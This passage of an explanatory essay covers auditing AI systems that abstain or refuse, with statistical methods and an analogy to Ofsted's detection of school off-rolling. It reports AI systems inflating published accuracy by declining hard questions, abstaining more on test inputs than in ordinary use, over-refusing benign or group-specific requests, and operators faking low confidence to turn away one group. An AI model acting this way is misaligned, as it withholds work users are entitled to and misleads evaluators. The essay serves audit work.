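These bounds are 15 points apart because the system abstained on 15 per cent of inputs. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, a 2026 paper on missing outcomes, shows that in general the range widens in proportion to the share of missing cases, and nobody can narrow it without more information or further assumptions. The published selective accuracy of 91.8 per cent is near the top of the range. Using it to estimate accuracy on all inputs means assuming that the withheld answers were as accurate as the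 ones the system gave.

Economists use similar bounds when surveys have missing answers. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) argues that conclusions based on weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while those that need strong ones are open to dispute. It criticises "incredible certitude", the habit of giving exact figures that depend on unsupported assumptions.

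However, the range may be too wide to be useful. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) calculated the best and worst cases for several measures of a classifier's performance when some correct labels were missing, and found the bounds too loose to be practical. For a model that gets 85 per cent of its answers right, the range is 81 to 86 per cent if it abstains on 5 per cent of questions, but 51 to 91 per cent if it abstains on 40 per cent.

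Bounds can at least show when a comparison is impossible. In the AA-Omniscience results, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 per cent of the questions right and 22 per cent wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. If both had to give a full answer to every question, Fable 5.1 would score between 68 and 78 per cent and Carbon between 59 and 95 per cent. Because these ranges overlap, the published figures do not show which model knows more.

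It is fairly safe to assume that the declined inputs are no easier for the system than the ones it answers. If so, all-input accuracy cannot be higher than selective accuracy, and the invented system's upper bound falls from 93 to 91.8 per cent. To narrow the range much further, the auditor needs some of the withheld answers.

### Sampling the shadow answers

Suppose the auditor picks 50 of the 150 declined inputs at random, has the system answer them, and finds that 20 answers are right. That is 40 per cent, which suggests about 60 of the 150 would have been right. Adding these to the 780 known correct answers gives about 840 out of 1,000, or 84 per cent.

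The margin of error comes from the 100 answers that the auditor has not seen:

1. The standard error of the 40 per cent is √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 50) = 0.069.
2. The auditor has already checked a third of the declined inputs, which reduces the uncertainty. Multiplying by √(100 ÷ 149) brings the standard error down to 0.057.
3. For a 95 per cent confidence interval, multiply by 1.96, which gives 0.111.
4. Only 15 per cent of all inputs are in doubt, so the margin for the whole system is 0.15 × 0.111 = 0.017.

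The estimate is therefore 84 per cent, plus or minus 1.7 points. The range has shrunk from 15 points to about 3.4, for the cost of marking 50 answers. If 40 per cent of the answers were right in a sample of any size, the margins would be:

| Shadow answers checked | Margin of error |
|---:|---:|
| 25 | ±2.6 points |
| 50 | ±1.7 points |
| 100 | ±0.8 points |
| 150 | None |

These margins apply to this set of 1,000 inputs. For predicting accuracy on future inputs of the same kind, the margin with 50 shadow answers rises to about 2.8 points, because the 1,000 are themselves a sample.

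The auditor, not the developer, should draw the sample, and only after the system has decided which inputs to decline. If a developer picked the 50 declined inputs with the highest confidence scores, the system might get 35 right. The estimated accuracy on all inputs would then be 88.5 per cent, and nothing in the calculation would show that the sample was biased.

Researchers have obtained shadow answers in several ways. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports an experiment that blocked the words a model used to begin an abstention, so it had to attempt every task. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes forcing a model to answer questions it had abstained on because the documents it found seemed insufficient. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues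 (2025) gave models true-or-false logic problems with "Unknown" as a third option, then removed that option and repeated the problems the models had answered "Unknown". Mohamadi and colleagues used the version of their model that almost never abstains as a substitute for the cautious versions.

| Task | Right on the abstained questions | Comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions answered from documents | 11% | 54% of the questions it chose to answer |
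| Mixed set of tasks, with abstention blocked | 14% | 42% of all tasks |
| Maths, small penalty for errors | 34% | 88.5% of all problems |
| Maths, large penalty for errors | 75% | 88.5% of all problems |
| True-or-false logic | 66% | 79% of all problems |

In every row, the abstained questions were harder than the others, which supports the assumption used to lower the upper bound. But the difference in difficulty varies so widely between systems that an auditor could not safely apply one system's figure to another.

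The maths model with the large penalty is a real example of a score raised by selection. It abstained on 34 per cent of problems and had a selective accuracy of 95.8 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent for the version with no penalty. The no-penalty version solved three-quarters of the problems that the cautious one mostly declined. On the remaining 1,660 problems, the no-penalty version was right about 95.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the cautious version's published figure. So nearly all of the seven-point rise came from declining problems. Users saw far fewer wrong answers (2.75 per cent of all problems, down from 11.4), but the number of correct answers fell by much more.

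Shadow answers can also make a system look more capable than it is, because some of them are lucky guesses. On a true-or-false question, a guess is right half the time. If a model can solve a share k of the questions it abstained on and guesses the rest, its accuracy on them is k + (1 − k) ÷ 2. Ling and colleagues found an accuracy of 66 per cent, which gives a k of 32 per cent, so the models could solve about a third of the problems they abstained on.

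The wording of the question also affects accuracy. Offering "Unknown" as an answer lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and offering an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect because the models used it as a substitute for "Unknown". An auditor who removes an option or blocks a phrase to get a shadow answer slightly changes the test conditions and should record the change.

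### The counterfactual score

An outside auditor may be unable to make a system answer when it abstains. For instance, a hospital comparing two commercial programs for reading scans may see only the results that each program gives. Choe and colleagues developed a method for this situation that estimates the counterfactual score, which is the average score a system would have had if it had not been allowed to abstain. When the score is accuracy, this is all-input accuracy.

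The method uses the answers that the system did give to estimate the ones it withheld from similar inputs. The invented system answered 50 of its 200 hard inputs and got 20 right, or 40 per cent. It answered all 800 easy inputs and got 95 per cent right. Applying these rates to every input gives:

(800 × 0.95 + 200 × 0.40) ÷ 1,000 = 84 per cent

The auditor reaches the right figure without seeing any shadow answers. The auditor can also count each answered hard input four times, because the system answered only one in four. The 20 correct answers then count as 80, and 760 + 80 is again 840.

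Real inputs are not labelled as easy or hard, so the auditor needs one statistical model to predict the score on each input and another to predict the chance of abstention. Choe and colleagues combine the two in a "doubly robust" estimate. Its bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so a moderate error in one adds little bias if the other is nearly right.

They tested the method on simulated data, with two classifiers whose counterfactual scores were 86 and 74 per cent. Their selective accuracies were 86 and 81 per cent, so abstention hid much of the difference. With flexible statistical models, the combined method's 95 per cent confidence intervals missed the true difference in 5 per cent of trials, as they should. Intervals based only on predicted scores missed it in at least 64 per cent of trials. But with simple linear models, the combined method's intervals missed it in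 every trial, because a straight line could not describe where the classifiers abstained.

The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that answers are "missing at random", meaning that once the auditor has taken the input into account, the system's abstaining gives no further information about whether its answer would have been right. This holds if the system has had no access to the test, because it cannot then use the correct answers to decide when to abstain, but it may fail if the test questions were in the training data. The second is that the auditor has described the inputs in enough detail. If the invented system had declined the most difficult of its hard inputs, an auditor who sorted inputs only into "easy" and "hard" would have overestimated its accuracy.

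The other assumption, called positivity, is that every input has some chance of being answered. Suppose the 150 declined inputs were all questions about children's doses, and a rule blocked every such question. The 50 hard inputs that the system answered would include none about children, so the auditor couldn't use them to estimate how well it handles those questions. The system could get anywhere from none to all of the 150 right, and the auditor would be back to a range of 78 to 93 per cent.

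Many real systems break this assumption, including any that applies a fixed confidence threshold and always gives the same input the same score. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that abstains once might answer on another attempt, but often it does not. When Ling and colleagues repeated the questions on which models had chosen "Unknown", the models chose it again all three times for 66.1 per cent of them, compared with the 8.2 per cent expected if each attempt had been independent.

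Choe and colleagues also tried their method on two image classifiers with fixed thresholds. It correctly found no difference between them. The researchers attributed this to the particular pair of classifiers, which happened to abstain on similar images and would have scored about equally on them.

To solve this, they propose that a regulator could require a vendor to give evaluators a version of the system that reveals its hidden answer in a minimum share of abstentions, agreed in advance. The vendor would not have to hand over the model itself. The random sample of 50 from 150 follows the same principle with a share of one-third.

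A system can have a high counterfactual score even if it abstains unwisely. In one of the paper's examples, two classifiers each decline 40 of 100 inputs. Classifier A would have got 32 of the 40 right and B only 24, so A has the higher counterfactual score, 90 per cent to B's 80. Condessa and colleagues proposed an older measure in 2017 that counts both the correct answers a system gives and the wrong answers it withholds. B scores higher on that measure, 72 per cent to A's 66, because more of its abstentions prevented an error. A hospital that might have to rely on the hidden answers when no radiologist is available should prefer A. The older measure is more useful for finding out whether a system declines cases needlessly.

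### Reviewing refused requests

None of these methods can show whether a safety refusal was right. A shadow answer shows only what the model was able to do. If an auditor forces a model to answer a request for help poisoning someone, the refusal was still correct even if the answer is accurate. People therefore have to read a random sample of the refused requests and judge each one against a written policy.

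In the earlier safety example, System B refused 345 requests, of which 95 were harmful and 250 benign. In a live service, nobody would know that split. Suppose reviewers read 100 of the 345, chosen at random, and decide that the system should have answered 72 of them. The same calculation as for shadow answers gives a total of about 248 wrongful refusals, plus or minus 26.

The reviewers also need a sample of the requests that the system answered. Without it, they would miss any harmful requests that got through, and they could not calculate the over-refusal rate, because its denominator includes the benign requests that the system answered. But System B answered 655 requests, only 5 of them harmful, so a random sample of 100 would contain fewer than one harmful request on average. Estimating the harmful-response rate would take a far larger sample or a separate test made up of known harmful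 requests. Mixing the sampled refused and answered requests, with the system's responses removed, would prevent reviewers from just agreeing with the system's decisions.

Reviewers will sometimes disagree. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), three of the researchers independently labelled whether each of 50 responses was a refusal, and each pair agreed on 82 to 90 per cent of them. The difficult cases included requests for Sherlock Holmes's medical records and for the GPS coordinates of Wonderland. Deciding whether a response is a refusal should be easier than deciding whether the refusal was justified.

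By contrast, *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) reports that two reviewers agreed, on all 128 examples, that a model should decline to answer. But these examples were for a published benchmark, contained too little evidence to support any answer, and did not involve safety. At least two people should judge each borderline safety request, and the auditor should publish how often they agreed.

Automated graders given this work can miss the harm that a refusal does. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, collected 720 responses from three small models to prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 refused any prompts. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second set, which asked what help to give, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

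Bias tests often discard refusals before scoring, which removes this difference from the results. Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and ran seven automated bias scorers on all the responses. None of the scorers detected the problem, and several made it look smaller. With refusals excluded, another copy of Llama 3.1 acting as the grader flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03 because the grader rated most polite refusals as unbiased. The nationality that the model refused more often therefore appeared to be treated more fairly when refusals were counted.

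One scorer did show a larger gap, but only because its list of offensive terms included the word "can", which it matched in every "I can't". When the researchers removed that entry, the increase disappeared.

A better grader would not solve this, because each scorer grades one response at a time, and a polite refusal looks much the same whichever group it concerns. The unfairness is visible only in a comparison of refusal rates between groups. Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing those rates next to the bias scores for answered prompts, with a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer. Human reviewers would need a sample of refused requests from each group, large enough to compare how often the refusals were wrong.

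## Telling score-driven removal from justified caution

Recalculating a score with the missing cases included shows how far abstention raised it, but not whether the system was right to abstain. A system can gain as many points by withholding dangerous guesses as by skipping questions to protect its score. To tell these apart, an auditor needs a standard for when abstaining is right, and evidence of why a developer departed from it.

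### When a system should abstain

The usual standard is Chow's rule, named after C.K. Chow, who published papers on machine recognition in 1957 and 1970. A system should abstain when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of abstaining. If a wrong answer costs E, abstaining costs A, and the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of answering is (1 − p) × E. The system should therefore answer only if:

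p > 1 − A ÷ E

Suppose a wrong answer from the pharmacy's chatbot costs £50 on average, counting staff time and harm to the customer, and passing a question to the pharmacist costs £5. The chatbot should answer when its chance of being right is above a threshold of 1 − 5 ÷ 50, or 90 per cent. An answer with a 95 per cent chance of being right has an expected cost of £2.50, which is less than the £5 for passing the question on. At 70 per cent the expected cost is £15, so the pharmacist should take the question. If a wrong answer cost £500, the threshold would be 99 per cent.

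The cost of abstaining should include the pharmacist's own mistakes. A 2 per cent chance of a £50 error adds £1, which lowers the threshold to 88 per cent. The cost can also differ between questions, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A customer who writes at three in the morning may wait hours for a pharmacist, so the chatbot should accept a slightly higher risk of error at night.

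Real systems can only approximate the rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has, and costs, which people usually don't know. The lack of exact probabilities is the smaller problem because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, a system needs to know only which side of the threshold an answer falls on. With a threshold of 80 per cent, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88 or 96 per cent. The costs are harder to set, because somebody has to decide how much weight to give a wrong dose or a long wait.

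### Whose costs count

Chow's rule does not specify who bears the costs. Suppose the chatbot's supplier has to compensate the pharmacy for every error, but pays only £1 of the £5 cost each time the pharmacist takes over. The chatbot has a 99 per cent chance of answering correctly on 600 of 1,000 questions, 95 per cent on another 200 and 70 per cent on the remaining 200.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Selective accuracy | Cost to everyone | Cost to the supplier |
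|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 76 | 92.4% | £3,800 | £3,800 |
| 90% | 800 | 16 | 98.0% | £1,800 | £1,000 |
| 98% | 600 | 6 | 99.0% | £2,300 | £700 |

A threshold of 90 per cent has the lowest total cost. Raising it to 98 per cent saves the supplier £300 and improves the published accuracy, but increases the total cost by £500. The supplier could truthfully say it had followed Chow's rule, using its own costs.

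Ofsted's definition of off-rolling depends on whether leaders acted in the school's interests rather than the pupil's, so applying it requires judging people as well as outcomes. Ofsted's *School inspection operating guide for inspectors* (2026) tells inspectors to consider the context of a decision and "the integrity of leaders' actions". They do not have to decide whether the decision was lawful.

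The two tests can give different results. A supplier that chose 98 per cent because it honestly overestimated the harm of an error would fail Chow's rule but would not have acted selfishly. Mixed motives are even harder to judge. In 2019 Ofsted's definition covered removals "primarily" in the school's interests, but the current wording omits that word, so it is less clear how inspectors should treat a move that helps both the school and the pupil.

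### How Ofsted chose which schools to question

In *Off-rolling in English schools*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Long and Danechi (2019) quote a March 2017 letter in which inspectors were told to check whether year groups had shrunk significantly by Year 11. In June 2018 Ofsted published a national version of this check. Of the pupils who were in Year 10 in January 2016, over 19,000 (about 4 per cent) were no longer on the same school's roll a year later.

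About 30 per cent of the leavers had special educational needs, compared with 13 per cent of all pupils, so a simple count would have picked out schools that take many such children. The analysts instead built a statistical model that predicted how many pupils each school would lose, given its pupils' gender, results at age 11, special needs and eligibility for free school meals. The list of schools then shortened in stages:

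- 2,900 schools had lost at least one pupil;
- 810 had lost five or more;
- 560 had lost significantly more than the model predicted;
- about 300 had done so two years running.

This adjustment is fairer to schools with disadvantaged intakes, but it can also hide off-rolling. If schools with many special needs pupils commonly push some of them out, those losses raise the number of leavers the model predicts for such schools, and it flags only the schools that lose even more.

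A year later, Ofsted repeated the analysis and flagged about 340 schools. They made up 11 per cent of secondary schools but accounted for 22 per cent of the leavers, an average of 13 pupils per school. Sixty per cent of the schools on the first list were also on the second. That suggests the losses were not just bad luck, although the two-year periods behind the lists overlapped. A school was listed if it had exceptional losses in two consecutive years, so a school on the first list needed only one more such year to appear on the second.

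Ofsted refused a freedom of information request to name the first 300 schools. According to Schools Week, Ofsted argued that naming them would cause speculation about when it would next inspect them, giving them time to prepare. Withholding the names also protected schools with good explanations from public suspicion, but it prevented anyone outside Ofsted from checking how well the screen worked.

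### What inspectors asked

Owen (2019), in *What is off-rolling, and how does Ofsted look at it on inspection?*, describes how inspectors questioned schools that had been flagged. Analysts told the lead inspector about any exceptional pupil losses before the visit. Inspectors then asked leaders who had left, why, and whether the leavers had anything in common. If most had special educational needs, inspectors asked how the school supported similar pupils who had stayed, and whether it had improved that support. They could also ask for evidence that managed moves had followed the statutory guidance.

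Between September 2018 and June 2019, Ofsted inspected around 100 schools with high pupil movement. Five inspection reports from that period explicitly mentioned off-rolling. In many other cases, inspectors heard ordinary explanations, such as families leaving the area or pupils moving to a nearby specialist school, for instance one for engineering.

Five is a low number, and inspectors may have missed cases. Schools Week's *Two more schools rapped by Ofsted for off-rolling* reports that some people doubted inspectors could investigate properly by speaking only to school leaders. Families who have left are hard to reach. Ofsted's current procedure requires a school to tell the parents of registered pupils about an inspection, including those whose children are suspended or in alternative provision, but not the parents of children who have already come off the roll.

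Leaders' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. In YouGov's (2019) survey for Ofsted, teachers said that schools might cite behaviour when off-rolling a pupil, but believed that academic achievement mattered more in the decision. They also described schools collecting behaviour records and letters to parents during the process. An inspector therefore cannot assume from a thick behaviour file that the pupil's behaviour led to the decision.

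### The inspection of Ormiston Denes Academy

Ofsted inspected Ormiston Denes Academy, a secondary school in Lowestoft, Suffolk, in June 2019. Allen-Kinross's *Ormiston school rapped for off-rolling pupils to PRU* reports that some pupils at the Suffolk Pupil Referral Unit were on the rolls of both the unit and the school until the end of Year 10. The school took them off its own roll at the start of Year 11. Inspectors concluded that it had done so in its own interests rather than the pupils', and that the practice was "well-established".

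Leaders had not hidden the arrangement. The lead inspector checked with the local authority, which confirmed that the school was following "local practice rather than statutory guidance". Inspectors did not accept this as a justification.

Fifteen pupils on reduced timetables were not in school at all, and one had been at home for a year. The school had recorded them in its registers as attending alternative provision, but they were working at home unsupervised. Leaders said the area had no suitable provision for them. Inspectors praised much about the school, including higher attainment and a positive culture of behaviour, but rated it inadequate because it had achieved this without proper regard for some of its most vulnerable pupils.

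Little else seems to have changed when the pupils were taken off the school's roll at the start of Year 11, and this is the strongest evidence about why it was done. They were already attending the referral unit, so the removal did not in itself give them new teachers or lessons, but it did take them out of the school's results. When a decision changes which pupils count in the results and has no evident benefit for the child, it is hard to find an educational reason for it.

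The trust that runs the school appointed a new principal and promised that the practices would not recur, and the council said it would issue new guidance. Tes' *Ormiston MAT gets DfE warning over off-rolling academy* reports that a regional schools commissioner then sent the trust a termination warning notice. By March 2025 the school had recovered, and Ofsted graded it good in all four areas (*Inspection report*, 2025).

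By the time Ofsted published its findings on Ormiston Denes in 2019, it had criticised at least six schools for off-rolling, including Ormiston Denes. Two of the others had similar local arrangements. The Sutton Academy in Merseyside transferred 12 pupils to the roll of the alternative provider they already attended, under a process agreed with the council. Neither the school's leaders nor the council's representative could give inspectors a convincing reason for the transfers. The principal called the inspection "political" and said Ofsted was using it to change local practice.

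Discovery Academy in Stoke-on-Trent moved ten Year 11 pupils to the rolls of good providers. Its trust said the effect on the school's league table score was "negligible". It also said the moves had made clear who was accountable for the pupils, according to Tes' *Reporter's take*. Ofsted still found off-rolling, though it rated the school good overall.

In all three cases, leaders could describe an established practice to an inspector. A deputy head who privately talks a parent into home education leaves much less evidence, so the confirmed cases may not be typical.

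### Findings that schools denied

Some inspection reports described off-rolling without using the term, and schools took advantage of this. Carr's *Ofsted tells inspectors to explicitly state when off-rolling is found* gives two examples from 2019, one of which is The Farnley Academy in Leeds. Leaders there "could not convincingly explain" why moving pupils to the roll of alternative provision was in each pupil's interests, but the school told parents that Ofsted had found no evidence of off-rolling.

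At East Point Academy in Suffolk, inspectors called the school's response to high pupil movement "flimsy", and the trust said the report made clear there was no evidence of off-rolling. In their notes, which Tes later obtained, the inspectors wrote that the school was "no longer off-rolling to AP [alternative provision] but this is new".

In September 2021 Ofsted told inspectors to use a set sentence whenever they found off-rolling: "This practice constitutes off-rolling according to Ofsted's definition." They could add context but could not omit the sentence. Ofsted would not amend earlier reports or say how many had described off-rolling without naming it, according to Tes' *Ofsted admits it failed to flag up off-rolling* (2021). The five reports from 2018/19 are therefore a minimum count even of the cases inspectors found.

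### Why a flag is not proof

Even an accurate screen can flag mostly innocent schools if few schools off-roll pupils. Suppose that 60 of 3,000 schools do, and that a screen catches 48 of them (80 per cent) but wrongly flags 294 of the other 2,940 (10 per cent).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Schools that off-roll | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Schools that do not | 294 | 2,646 | 2,940 |
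| All schools | 342 | 2,658 | 3,000 |

Only 48 of the 342 flagged schools (14 per cent) off-roll. The flag is still useful, because a school picked at random has only a 2 per cent chance of off-rolling. But publishing the list as a list of offenders would wrongly accuse 294 schools.

The percentage depends heavily on how common off-rolling is. If 300 schools did it, the same screen would catch 240 and wrongly flag 270, so 47 per cent of the flagged schools would be guilty. Nobody knows how many schools off-roll pupils, so nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for Ofsted's lists. The five reports from around 100 inspections could mean that most flagged schools were innocent or that inspectors could not prove what had happened.

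A second stage helps if it uses different evidence from the screen. Suppose inspectors visit all 342 flagged schools, correctly identify 90 per cent of those that off-roll, and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the others. They would make about 43 correct findings and 15 false ones, so roughly three-quarters of their findings would be right. Repeating the screen with another year of the same data would help much less, because a school near a popular engineering college, for example, will lose pupils every year.

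### Warning signs in AI systems

An abstention log can produce flags of the same kind, and they need the same care.

A system may abstain more on scored inputs than on others, or more often just before an evaluation. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot declines 15 per cent of the questions in a public test but only 5 per cent of those from customers. The test questions may be harder, so an auditor can send the same 1,000 questions through the test and then mix them into ordinary traffic. If the chatbot declines 150 in the test and 50 in ordinary use, difficulty cannot explain the difference, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 26 questions.

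Even then, the supplier may have tested a newer version, or the model may have responded to the test's format without anyone intending it. The auditor should compare the versions and settings, and check whether abstention fell again after the test. In the equivalent case in schools, Ofsted tells inspectors that both leadership and behaviour are likely to receive the lowest grade if leaders deliberately sent pupils away on the day of an inspection because of it.

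Another warning sign is abstention on inputs that the system would have answered correctly. Shadow answers can reveal this, but under Chow's rule some of it is unavoidable. With a 90 per cent threshold, a system should withhold an answer that has an 85 per cent chance of being correct, even though about 85 of every 100 such answers would have been correct.

The auditor therefore has to look at the answers that a change caused the system to withhold, because the average for everything it withholds can mislead. Raising the chatbot's threshold from 90 to 98 per cent made it decline 200 more of the 1,000 questions, and it would have got 190 of them right. That is 95 per cent, above the 90 per cent at which answering becomes worthwhile, so those questions were worth answering. Declining them still raised selective accuracy, because the answers the chatbot continued to give were right 99 per cent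 of the time. The caution looks justified if the auditor counts all 400 questions declined at the new threshold, of which the chatbot would have got 330 right, or 82.5 per cent. But that figure includes the 200 questions it was already declining before the change.

The innocent explanation is that the chatbot's confidence estimates were poor. If it gave those 200 answers a confidence of 80 per cent, the threshold was sensible but the estimates were inaccurate. If it gave them 95 per cent, somebody had chosen a threshold that rejected them even at that confidence, and the auditor should ask why.

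A threshold should depend on how bad an error is compared with abstaining. A threshold of 90 per cent implies that an error is 10 times as bad, and 98 per cent implies 50 times. A developer who moves from one to the other should be able to explain why errors became worse or abstaining became less of a problem. Perhaps a customer came to harm, or the pharmacy hired a second pharmacist. A new model may also need a new threshold because its confidence scores run higher than the old model's.

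Many honest developers will have no written reason for their abstention threshold, since they seldom know exactly how much harm wrong answers and abstentions do. A missing explanation is therefore weak evidence of score-driven removal unless the developer had agreed to keep one. Messages and test results from when the threshold was chosen are more informative. If staff compared three thresholds by their effect on a benchmark and never mentioned users, the benchmark was probably the reason. Ofsted's suggested wording for school reports treats the lack of a convincing explanation as part of the finding. That is reasonable where statutory guidance already sets out what a school should do, but few AI developers have an equivalent rule.

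Abstentions may also be concentrated in one group of users. Jones and colleagues found that a system can do worse for one group without anyone planning it. The group may also ask harder questions, as parents asking about children's doses probably do. An auditor should compare abstention rates on questions of similar difficulty and check whether the system's confidence is equally reliable for each group. The auditor can also use the inspectors' question about the pupils who stayed. A developer who has known for a year that the chatbot declines most questions in one dialect, and has done nothing about it, should explain why, even if the original cause was innocent.

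### Checking whether confidence is artificially low

An operator can falsify a model's confidence scores. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe a lender that wants to avoid a certain group without openly rejecting them. It makes its model report false uncertainty about those applicants, who then face a long review and may give up. An ordinary accuracy check would miss this, because the answers the model ranks highest are as accurate as before.

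However, the confidence scores no longer match the results. When a well-calibrated model gives a set of answers 55 per cent confidence, about 55 per cent of them are right. Suppose the lender's model gives its decisions on 200 applicants from one group 55 per cent confidence, but 188 of them, or 94 per cent, are right. Its confidence scores for this group are much too low.

An average over all applicants could hide the problem. If the 200 were among 10,000 applicants, their gap of 39 points would add less than one point to the average gap. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose checking each band of confidence separately. In their test on loan data, the affected group was about 2 per cent of the total. The average gap rose from 0.9 to 2.9 points, but in the affected band it was 11 points.

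They also use cryptography to prove that the scores came from the model in use, without revealing the model to the auditor. The proof took under half a second per loan record but more than five minutes per image for a larger model, so the method may be impractical for very large systems.

The check works only if the auditor's test data include enough people from the affected group. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection became less reliable as they removed members of that group. They also warn that models can be badly calibrated by accident, so a failed check is a reason to investigate further. Passing the check doesn't clear the developer either, because it does not examine where the developer set the threshold. The chatbot with a 98 per cent threshold would pass because it has accurate confidence scores.

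### From flag to finding

An auditor could combine these tests in the following order.

1. Recalculate the score with the withheld answers included. If the whole gain remains, abstention did not produce it, though users may still have other complaints about refusals.
2. Compare the abstention rate with the rate that the difficulty of the inputs would predict. Treat an unexpectedly high rate as a flag, and do not publish it as an accusation.
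3. Test the innocent explanations. Send the same questions inside and outside the evaluation, examine the answers that the latest change withheld, and check calibration in each group.
4. Ask the developer for the reason and for the costs behind it. Compare the reply with records from before the score came out, since anyone can write a justification afterwards.
5. Find out what happened to the people whose questions the system declined, and speak to some of them. Ofsted's difficulty in reaching families who have left shows what an auditor misses by interviewing only the organisation under investigation.
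6. Choose the finding that the evidence supports, and name it in plain words.

| Finding | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Justified caution | The costs to users and others support the threshold |
| Mistaken caution | The costs do not support it, but the developer had an honest reason |
| Unexplained | The costs do not support it, and the records do not show why the developer chose it |
| Self-serving | The developer chose it to save itself money or trouble at users' expense |
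| Score-driven | The developer chose it to raise a published score at users' expense |

Suppose the chatbot's supplier raised the threshold to 98 per cent a week before a public test and lowered it again the week after. If a message from the time shows that staff wanted to reach 99 per cent accuracy, the finding is "score-driven". If the message mentions only the compensation the supplier pays for errors, the finding is "self-serving", even though the score rose by just as much. If there is no message, the timing is suspicious, but the auditor should report the finding as "unexplained" so that the supplier cannot claim the audit cleared it.
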